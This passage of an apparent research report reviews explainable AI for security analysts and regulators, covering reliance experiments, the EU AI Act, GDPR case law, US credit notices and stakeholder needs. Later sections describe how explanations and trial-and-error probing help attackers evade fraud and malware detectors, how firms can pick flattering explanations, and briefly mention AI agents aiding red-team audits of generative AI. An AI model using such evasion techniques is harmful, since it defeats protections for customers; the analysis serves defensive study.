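| Final answer matched wrong advice | 61% | 61% | 59% | 52% |
| Final answer matched correct advice | 91% | 91% | 94% | 88% |
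| Median viewing time | 2.6 s | 4.0 s | 7.8 s | 8.8 s |

Staging almost doubled viewing time, but none of the planned comparisons between displays gave clear evidence of a difference. People switched to wrong advice less often with staging (22% of cases compared with 33%), partly because more of their initial answers already matched that advice, leaving fewer to switch. Among initial answers that differed from the advice, the rates were about 35% and 46%. This evidence is too uncertain, and the task too unlike triage, to justify slowing analysts down.

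### Linking each claim to its source

The evidence for source links is stronger. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults answered hard factual questions with a language model's help, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw the model's answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

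| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Minutes on a correct answer | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes on a wrong answer | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Links alone led people to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, while explanations made them agree more with both right and wrong answers. When the model gave links and explanations together, people followed wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither. Fluent explanations may therefore cancel much of the protection that links provide.

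Compared with showing the answer alone, adding links took participants about 11 seconds longer when the model was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the average is about 15 extra seconds per question. The extra time on wrong answers may be useful, since some participants said they changed their answer after finding that a source contradicted the model.

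However, participants opened at least one source in only about 28% of the tasks with links alone, and slightly less often when there was also an explanation. Links still made them more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong. A SOC tool could avoid some of this by showing the log entry next to the claim, much as Banstola and colleagues' agent did with screenshots.

The sources in the experiment were real and relevant to the question, but a real log entry may be irrelevant, as the agent's malware lookup was. Linking claims to log entries could still expose guesses. If a tool had to link every claim in the jsmith rationale, it would find no log entry for the stolen password and would need to remove that claim or label it as a hypothesis. The analyst would then know what still needed checking.

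### The planned test of attack-path maps

An attack-path map shows the steps an intruder may have taken from one machine to the next. In *BRIDGING THE TRUST GAP*, Lapke (2026) plans to compare these maps with counterfactuals and feature attributions, and measure security analysts' trust, decision quality and workload in simulated attacks. A search in October 2026 found no published results.

Maps could show how alerts are related, which Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees wanted. But they could also make unrelated events look connected, because an arrow between two machines suggests that one event led to the other. A useful test would include some false paths and record how often analysts accept them.

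### An order for testing

A SOC can start by checking whether its detector's scores are calibrated, which requires no interface change. Low scores are the hardest to check because analysts have usually closed those alerts without investigating them, but the cost threshold of 0.09 falls in that range. Investigating 100 alerts scored around 0.09 would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. If nine proved to be attacks, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 16%, a range narrow enough to reveal a badly wrong score.

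The SOC can then replay past alerts to estimate how much work a cost-based threshold would create. If the threshold sent analysts 250 more alerts a day, at ten minutes each, they would need about 42 extra hours a day. That workload would rule out the threshold before anyone designed a display around it.

Linked sources are a sensible first change to test with analysts, because the evidence for them is strongest and they let people check claims directly. The next change could be to display specific limitations, based on the errors found during calibration. Judgement-first and staged displays should come later, since they may slow the handling of every alert. The SOC should add one change at a time and compare it with the current display, using the same advice in both.

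A SOC running these tests would need about 150 decisions on wrong advice for each display, or 15 from each of ten analysts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48%. If a quarter of the advice were wrong, each analyst would have to triage 60 alerts per display, which takes two hours at two minutes an alert. The SOC would actually need somewhat more decisions than this, because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar.

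If a display passes, a few analysts could try it on live alerts, including occasional alerts from planted attacks that the AI wrongly recommends closing. Before this trial starts, the SOC should decide how many extra minutes per alert it will accept for each additional attack caught. Otherwise it may keep the display because analysts like it.

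## What must be explained to regulators?

A SOC can choose its displays by how well analysts make decisions with them. An organisation whose AI helps decide who gets a loan or a visa has less freedom, because the law sets out what it must explain and to whom. There are three such requirements, though people often discuss them as a single demand for "explainability".

Suppose a bank's AI scores Ana's loan application at 540, below the bank's cut-off of 580, and a loan officer turns her down. The bank owes Ana an explanation. The officer needs to know what the score means and when it tends to be wrong, and must be free to overrule it. An authority that inspects the bank or its supplier needs evidence that the system complies with the law, such as test results, design documents and logs. Test results can show how many applicants the model wrongly turned down, which the reasons for one refusal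 can't, but they don't explain Ana's refusal.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system between the provider, which develops it and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties below apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including most credit scoring of individuals.

| Provision | Who owes it | Who benefits | What they owe |
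|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 11 and 12 | Provider | Mainly authorities | Technical documentation, and a system that logs events automatically |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions covering accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output |
| Article 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | The person overseeing the system | The means to interpret, overrule and stop it |
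| Article 26 | Deployer | Overseers, affected people, authorities | Competent oversight, notice that AI is in use, retained logs, cooperation |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

In the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy the provider measured and the circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups. If Ana's bank learns from them that the model is less accurate for people with short credit histories, its officers have a reason to check those applications more carefully. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and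 the Article doesn't prescribe SHAP charts or any other format.

Article 14 is the provision closest to trust calibration. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. But the Article sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and doesn't prescribe a test for it. Even if a provider supplied a warning, a feature chart and an override button, the bank's officers might still follow 80% of the wrong recommendations.

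The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is stricter. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. If each person accepted 20% of wrong matches, both would accept only 4% of them if their mistakes were independent, but close to 20% if the same resemblances fooled them both.

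Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for what happens after purchase. Ana's bank must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell her that it is using a high-risk system. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Someone who complains after eight months may therefore find that the log of their case is gone. However, banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, which may have to be kept for longer.

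Ana's own right to an explanation comes from Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank might tell Ana that the AI scored her application below the cut-off, that an officer checked her payslips and followed the score, and that two missed payments and her existing debts counted most against her. The bank does not have to show her the model's calculations. An account of the AI's role is still useful because it would reveal if an officer had simply accepted the score.

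The right doesn't cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can make other exceptions. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

### Evidence for an authority

An authority checking compliance starts with the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The provider must prepare it before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. It covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data, the tests and their results, and an assessment of the oversight measures. An investigator can use the logs to reconstruct what the system did in use.

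A provider must hand over documentation when an authority makes a reasoned request. Authorities can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and the documents and tests have proved insufficient. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents. These bodies ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary.

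For most of the listed high-risk uses, providers assess their own compliance before selling the system. An authority may therefore first read the documentation years later, after a complaint. It then needs to know which version of the model scored Ana, what data went in and what the officer did with the result. An explanation generated during the investigation with a newer version of the model might not describe the calculation that led to her refusal.

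### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed most of these duties. Articles 11 to 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In October 2026, neither Ana's bank nor its supplier has to comply with these articles yet.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose start date the Omnibus did not change, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so the right does not yet cover any system. Preparing explanations now would be more cautious, particularly since data protection law may already require them.

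If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A credit-scoring model that a bank has used since 2025 could therefore stay outside these rules for years. The exemption also covers new copies of the model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must instead comply by 2 August 2030.

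Providers also lack an agreed way to demonstrate compliance. A system that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 but are still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its staff have since updated.

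### Which security tools are high-risk

Annex III does not list ordinary SOC tools that rank alerts or flag suspicious logins. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive and base classification on what the provider intends the system to do. The system's autonomy matters far less. An agent that isolates machines without human approval is not high-risk for that reason, and having an officer sign every refusal does not by itself exempt a credit-scoring system from the rules.

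| Use of AI | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking alerts in a company's SOC | Not listed |
| Watching a power grid's networks for intruders, and nothing else | Not high-risk |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions | High-risk |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excepted from the credit-scoring category |
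| Scoring employees' behaviour at work | Can be high-risk |
| Judging the reliability of evidence for the police | High-risk |
| Assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter the EU | High-risk |
| Any use exclusively for national security | Outside the Act |

Critical infrastructure causes the most confusion. The high-risk list includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Under Recital 55, in the Act's introductory text, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" don't count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, applies this to a tool that monitors grid networks and alerts security staff to intruders or malware. The tool is not high-risk, although an attack it missed could cause a blackout.

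The word "solely" limits the exclusion. If the same product also decided when to shut down a turbine to prevent an explosion, its purpose would include protecting people and property, and the exclusion would probably no longer apply. Under the Omnibus, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, so a vendor that sells one product for both jobs would benefit from separating them clearly.

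The Commission's draft examples are hard to reconcile. It treats a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as shutdowns as high-risk. Another tool warns the control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads, and the Commission does not treat it as high-risk because it is one precaution among several. A company whose tool falls between the two will have to judge how much the grid's safe operation depends on that tool, at least until the Commission settles the final version.

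The fraud exception is narrow. *Annex I*, a copy of the list from the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, shows it attached to the entry on creditworthiness and credit scores. The law firm William Fry notes that the entry on life and health insurance has no equivalent. An insurer that prices such policies with AI can't avoid the rules by using the same system to look for fraud, unless the fraud function is properly a separate system with its own purpose.

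A SOC could most easily overlook the entry on employment, which includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A detector that looks for stolen passwords evaluates logins, and only incidentally the employees who make them. A tool that scores each employee's loyalty and reports the lowest scorers to their managers is much more likely to be high-risk. "Insider threat" products, which watch for staff who steal data, fall between these two, and whether they are high-risk may depend on how the vendor describes and designs them. Employers who use a high-risk system at work must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand.

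Biometric logins are also usually not high-risk under the Act, because it exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face recognition on a laptop. But remote identification is on the high-risk list.

In law enforcement, the list covers lie detectors, profiling during investigations, and assessments of how reliable evidence is or how likely someone is to become a victim, offend or reoffend. At borders, it covers lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, help with asylum and visa applications, and identifying people, but not checking travel documents. These entries don't cover a police force's use of AI to defend its own network, but they probably do cover its use of AI to judge whether a suspect's log files are genuine.

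The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. If police later used an excluded system to profile suspects in ordinary criminal cases, the Act would apply to that use.

### A phone contract and the right to an explanation

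A security tool outside the AI Act's high-risk rules can still be subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

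In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what that phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency cited trade secrecy and lost in court, but the city of Vienna then refused to enforce the decision, holding that the agency had already given her enough information. CK challenged that refusal in a Viennese court, which asked the Court of Justice how much an explanation had to contain.

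The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because she needed to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The Court suggested that an agency could tell someone how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

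Ana's bank could tell her that with one missed payment instead of two she would have scored 590 and passed. She might also have passed if she were ten years older. She can't change her age, but it could matter more to her than the missed payment if she suspects unlawful discrimination. A single well-chosen example can therefore leave out the principle she most needs to know.

The word "actually" also makes fidelity a legal matter. If a language model wrote Ana's letter without information about how the scoring model calculated her score, she could spend months correcting something that did not affect it.

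The Court ruled that an agency claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. An authority may therefore examine a scoring method in detail while the person scored receives a summary.

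CK's case also shows why a company that never met the customer can be responsible. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise the agency could say it had only calculated a score, and the phone company could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

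If a loan officer genuinely makes the decision, weighing the score among other evidence, Article 22 of the GDPR would usually not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act still could, because it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output whether or not a person made them. If the bank refused Ana automatically, the GDPR would already give her most of what Article 86 offers.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a SOC's response to an alert depends largely on what that response does to the person involved. Locking an employee out for an hour would rarely be significant enough, but automatically suspending them without pay could well be, even though the detector that raised the alert is not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

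### What financial supervisors ask for

Financial supervisors have to judge whether a bank can control a model over years and thousands of loans. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examined how AI complicates this in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports supervisors worldwide. They found that existing guidance on model risk seldom mentions explainability explicitly. But the guidance does require banks to document a model, have it independently validated, monitor it and answer for it to senior management, which a bank can hardly do if nobody understands the model.

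They warn that current explanation methods are an unreliable basis for that work. The methods can be inaccurate or unstable, and an explanation of one decision may not generalise to the rest of the model. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. If a bank uses LIME twice to explain Ana's refusal, random differences in the altered copies could make debt the main reason the first time and income the second. A validator would have no way to tell which is right, and averaging the two runs would only hide the disagreement.

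Even perfect explanations of individual decisions would not answer a supervisor's main questions. Thousands of accurate explanations of decisions made when unemployment was low don't show how the model will treat applicants in a recession. The supervisor also needs tests on data from earlier downturns, limits on when the bank may use the model, and a plan for replacing it if it fails.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that supervisors weigh explainability against performance rather than ban every model that is hard to explain. Supervisors could accept less explainability where a model performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, they consider tighter restrictions, such as confining complex models to certain kinds of risk or setting a floor on the capital requirement. Suppose a standard formula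 requires €100 million of capital and the AI model only €60 million. With a floor of 70% of the standard requirement, the bank would have to hold €70 million. A floor limits the damage from a mistake that no explanation has revealed, though it doesn't improve the model's assessment of loans.

This approach is sensible for capital but less satisfactory for Ana. A bank might satisfy the supervisor by showing that its complex model makes fewer mistakes overall and has good safeguards. It would still fail in its duty to Ana if it couldn't tell her accurately why it refused her.

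### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law gives applicants a more direct right to reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The duty applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or an AI made the decision, so nobody first has to establish that the decision was automated or the system high-risk.

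The reasons must be the principal ones the lender actually used, but they can be brief. The official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. It also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60 points and an applicant scores 40:

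| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 26 | 27 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 40 | 62 | 76 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's largest shortfalls are existing debt (11 points) and length of residence (7). Compared with all applicants, the largest are payment history (18) and existing debt (12). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore lawfully name either debt and length of residence or debt and payment history for the same applicant and score. The first comparison is probably more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, since it shows where people who just passed did better.

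A lender using a scorecard can read each factor's points directly, but one using a complex model has to estimate each factor's contribution, so the weaknesses of SHAP and LIME can affect the reasons in the letter. The American rule gets short, specific reasons to more people than Article 22 of the GDPR does, because it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. But an applicant who is told only "length of residence" learns much less about the procedure than CK was entitled to know, and the letter gives an authority no evidence of how well the model works for other applicants.

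## How do analysts' needs differ from regulators' needs?

A bank's fraud analyst and its regulator may both have to examine the same automated decision. Suppose Ben, on holiday in Lisbon, tries to pay €900 for a camera, and his bank's model blocks the payment as suspected fraud. The analyst must decide within minutes whether to let the payment through. The regulator, who may see the case a year later, must decide whether the bank can justify how it blocks payments.

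### One blocked payment

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could have blocked Ben's payment. It uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 250. The model scores each card payment on 87 features, including the amount, the distance from the cardholder's home region, whether the device is familiar and how much the cardholder has spent in the past hour, day and week. The bank allows 200 milliseconds to calculate the features, score the payment and explain the score. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst.

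The bank in Mestre and colleagues' report is a "representative system profile", not a real deployment, although they call the report an empirical validation. They took stakeholders' requirements from the literature and expert judgement, and report no interviews or tests with analysts, compliance staff or regulators. The case therefore illustrates well what each party might need, but it isn't evidence of what they want.

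The system handles 4.2 million payments a day, of which about 0.08%, or 3,360, are fraudulent. It catches 83% of the frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. If those rates hold in daily use,

frauds caught = 0.83 × 3,360 ≈ 2,790

payments flagged = 2,790 / 0.71 ≈ 3,930

genuine payments flagged = 3,930 − 2,790 = 1,140

Ben's payment is one of about 1,140 genuine ones that the system flags that day, while it misses about 570 frauds.

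Nobody can intervene within 200 milliseconds, so the analyst can only help Ben after the payment is blocked, preferably while he is still in the shop. The analyst can use an explanation that the foreign shop and the large amount raised the score to decide what to check. But to decide whether the payment is genuine, the analyst needs evidence about it, such as whether Ben entered his PIN, bought a flight to Lisbon last week or has just confirmed the purchase by text message. The analyst also needs the authority to release the payment.

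A regulator could not tell from any of that whether the bank blocks payments fairly. Suppose customers born abroad make 10% of all genuine payments but 40% of those the system wrongly flags. The system would then flag their genuine payments six times as often as other customers' (0.40/0.10 compared with 0.60/0.90). An analyst could read a faithful explanation of every block that week without noticing this, because seeing the pattern requires comparing error rates across groups.

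The regulator also needs evidence that human oversight works. About 29% of flagged payments are legitimate. If analysts review a typical sample but release only 2% of it, they are missing most of the payments the model wrongly flagged, however clear the explanations are.

To examine Ben's complaint a year later, the regulator has to reconstruct the decision, as an authority would for Ana's loan. It needs the model version, the input values, the threshold that applied at the time, and a log of what the analyst saw and did.

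| | Analyst | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this payment go through? | Does the bank have its system under control, and did it treat Ben properly? |
| Timing | Within minutes, while an override can still help | During an inspection, or months after a complaint |
| Scope | One payment and recent activity on the account | All payments, including those the model approved, under every version of the model |
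| Evidence | PIN, device, travel, the customer's reply | Error rates by group, model versions, logs, override records, saved inputs |
| Consequence of a bad explanation | An honest customer is stranded, or a thief gets the money | A harmful system stays in use, or the bank has to withdraw a sound one |

Mestre and colleagues try to meet such needs by choosing among explanation techniques. They rate each technique from 1 to 5 on several properties and combine the ratings into scores for compliance, users and developers. For example,

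compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability

SHAP scores 3 for auditability and 4 for traceability, for a combined score of 3.4. The paper raises this to 3.91 because the system acts without prior human approval. It recommends SHAP for every payment and counterfactuals when a customer disputes a block or an analyst reviews one. For compliance reports, it recommends a decision tree that is refitted weekly to approximate the model.

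This division of labour is plausible, but a small change in one rating can change the ranking. Lowering SHAP's auditability rating from 3 to 2 would move it from second to fourth overall among the five techniques. More importantly, none of the techniques supplies an error rate, an override record or the version of the model that blocked Ben's payment, so a technique could get full marks for compliance and still leave out most of what the regulator needs.

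### Dividing people into stakeholder groups

Mestre and colleagues put compliance officers and regulators in the same group, although a compliance officer works for the bank that the regulator inspects. The earlier *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four groups: developers, who build AI applications; theorists, who study how AI works; users; and "ethicists". The ethicists include policymakers, lawyers and critics concerned with fairness and accountability, so a regulator fits best in that group. Users include everyone involved in a process that the AI affects, which puts the analyst and Ben in the same group, even though only one of them can release the payment. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed six roles, including a separate one for examiners such as auditors, and that division suits the blocked payment better.

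The transparency standard P7001, from the engineering organisation IEEE, takes another approach. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the standard as covering end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. This list usefully separates two parts of a regulator's work, certification and investigation. A certifier needs to know how the developer tested a system, while an investigator needs to know what happened in a particular incident. A financial supervisor may have to do both jobs.

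Security researchers often don't say who their explanations are for. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed 75 studies and found that 17 didn't specify a stakeholder and six treated a model's users and its designers as the same. Their own list of stakeholders doesn't include regulators as a separate group. Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, also call for explanations tailored to different stakeholders. If researchers don't specify an audience, they can measure an explanation's fidelity but can't decide whose decisions it should improve.

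Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that role labels confuse what people know with what they need. A label such as "model consumer" covers both doctors and patients, who need very different explanations. An auditor may want as much detail about individual cases as a developer does, despite knowing less about machine learning. Needs also change as people gain experience, even if their job stays the same.

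Suresh and colleagues propose describing people's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs range from long-term goals to immediate tasks. A fraud analyst might have years of personal knowledge of card theft but no formal knowledge of machine learning, while a newly hired supervisor with a statistics degree might have formal knowledge of machine learning but no personal knowledge of card theft. Suresh and colleagues used these categories to describe 58 papers, which shows that the categories are flexible but not that they predict needs better than roles do.

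In the case of the blocked payment, roles predict some needs well. The analyst's job determines the question and the deadline, and the regulator's legal powers determine which records it can demand. Roles are much less useful for deciding how technical an explanation should be. Needs also depend on the task. A regulator investigating Ben's complaint needs evidence about his PIN and his trip, much as the analyst did, and an analyst who has to defend the block in court needs the logs. Interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, which Winikoff and colleagues describe, similarly found that people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times. The table above therefore describes what people need when stopping a fraud or supervising a bank better than it describes what every analyst or regulator needs.

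### What supervisors told researchers

The most direct evidence on regulators' needs comes from the Netherlands. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large banks and two supervisory authorities. Six of the interviews were with the supervisors. One of the researchers worked at the Dutch central bank, which probably made access easier but is also a reason to want an independent study.

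The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk and detecting money laundering. Kuiper and colleagues listed ten types of information an explanation might draw on, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system. They asked the supervisors which types they needed, and asked the banks which types they thought supervisors needed.

| Use of AI | Types supervisors wanted (of 10) | Types banks thought supervisors needed (of 10) |
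|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 10 | 6 at one bank, 10 at another |
| Credit risk | 10 | 6 at the only bank that answered |
| Money laundering | 10 | 4 at one bank; 9 at another, and a tenth in part |

Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors take a broader view of explainability than banks do. The supervisors wanted to understand the whole process around a model, while bank staff tended to focus on explaining the model itself. But two of the five bank responses were almost the same as the supervisors'. The gap comes from the other three, in which bank staff rejected the idea that supervisors needed the reasons for a particular outcome. In two of those three, they also rejected accuracy as a need. Every response included the principles behind the system's design and how it was developed and tested.

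The supervisors' answers can't show which information matters most, because they said yes to all ten types and didn't have to choose among them. A better question would be which three they would ask for first if they had one day to examine a bank. Kuiper and colleagues also suggest that bank staff may have understood the law differently, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

In the interviews, one consumer credit supervisor mainly protected borrowers through lending standards, which limit how much a bank may lend to someone in a given financial position, whatever its AI recommends. These limits protect borrowers even if nobody can explain the model. In credit risk, banks mostly used logistic regression, a relatively simple statistical model, partly because more complex models might not meet requirements for traceability and replication. A bank had to run a new model alongside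 the old one for at least three years before getting approval.

Banks had more freedom in money-laundering detection. One supervisor accepted any type of AI that a bank could properly explain both internally and to the supervisor, and decided case by case whether the explanation was sufficient. Within the banks, explanations were mainly for investigators. At one bank, investigators received SHAP values with each flagged transaction. At another, they also checked many sources outside the model, while separate quality-assurance analysts assessed the model's output. So even within a bank, investigators and the analysts who assess the model may need different information.

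Newer studies add little about regulators. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 finance professionals, who considered accuracy and legal compliance essential and thought a system had to be easy to understand to be usable. It recommends that firms document how they balance the three for risk committees, supervisors and clients, but its findings describe the industry's experience. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes closer to a regulator's work. Seventy-one auditors tested generative AI with and without the help of AI agents, and four responsible AI practitioners then examined records of the tests. The agents helped auditors find more successful attacks, but they also influenced where the auditors looked next. A regulator reading such a record would want to know which judgements came from a person. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues advise supervisors, but their advice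 reflects their own views rather than a study of what supervisors need.

There is much less evidence on regulators than on analysts. Rastogi and colleagues interviewed 24 SOC professionals, and other researchers have logged analysts' clicks, timed their decisions and compared an AI's drafts with the reports analysts filed. The evidence on regulators consists of six interviews at two Dutch authorities and some studies of people in related jobs. None of these studies gave regulators an explanation and checked whether they then judged a system correctly. Regulators, like analysts, might therefore feel more confident with an explanation without making better decisions.

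### When an explanation helps the attacker

In an example from Mestre and colleagues, a bank blocks a customer's payment and explains, with a counterfactual, that it would have gone through if the amount had been below £120 and the shop had been in the customer's registered country. This is useful to an honest customer, but a thief with a stolen card could also learn from it to spend less than £120 in the cardholder's registered country.

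Nadeem and colleagues describe experiments in which explanations helped attackers. Demetrio and colleagues used feature attributions to find a few bytes in a malware file that they could change to evade a detector. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose which features to tamper with in a detector's training data, and their attack succeeded up to three times as often as one that didn't use explanations. These experiments show what attackers could do with explanations, but not how often real attackers obtain them.

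Secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from learning by trial and error. Suppose the bank blocks foreign payments above a fixed limit somewhere between €0 and €1,000. A thief who halves the range with each attempt can find the limit to within €10 in seven attempts, because halving €1,000 seven times leaves a range of about €8. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the limit in one attempt. Finding a way past a model with 87 features would take more attempts, and each might lead the bank to cancel a card, so secrecy does help. But it only slows a thief down, so it is a weak reason to refuse customers any explanation.

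Banks may also keep details from their own staff. At one of the Dutch banks, mortgage staff saw only a traffic-light colour for the model's assessment, so that nobody could game the system. This makes it harder to push a favoured applicant through, but also harder to notice when the colour is wrong.

The conflict may be smaller for fraud analysts, because security analysts tend to want evidence about the case more than details of the model's internals. The bank could show the analyst on Ben's case the PIN check, the device and Ben's recent flight without revealing the threshold or how much each feature counts. The regulator has a stronger claim to those details and can receive them in confidence. It still has to guard them, since a report showing which frauds the model misses would help a thief. An authority or a court can decide how much the customer sees, as the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*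 case established for trade secrets.

### When the company chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a context adversarial when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. When a customer contests a bank's decision, for example, the bank has a reason to choose the explanation that makes it look best. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, they argue that methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals make this easy. In a cooperative context, such as a developer debugging a model, both sides want the most informative explanation.

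The bank doesn't have to lie. Suppose a much simpler model gives every payment 0.10, adds 0.40 if the shop is abroad and adds 0.30 if the amount is over €500. Ben's payment scores 0.80. SHAP compares it with a reference set of other payments, which the bank chooses. For a model that simply adds points, each contribution is

points × (1 − share of reference payments with the same feature)

Suppose 5% of all customers' payments and 80% of frequent travellers' payments are to shops abroad, and 10% in each set are over €500. The bank could then give either of these explanations:

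| | Compared with all customers | Compared with frequent travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Shop abroad | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| Over €500 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The main reason for the block is the foreign shop when the reference set is all customers, but the amount when the reference set is frequent travellers. Both calculations are correct, and a bank accused of treating foreign payments unfairly would prefer the second.

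Bordt and colleagues show that companies can make similar choices with real data. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also found that two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could have quite different SHAP explanations, even for the predictions they agreed on. A bank can therefore influence its explanations through its choice of method, settings, reference set or model. Nadeem and colleagues describe another risk, "fairwashing", in which a company uses a simplified model to make an unfair one look fair.

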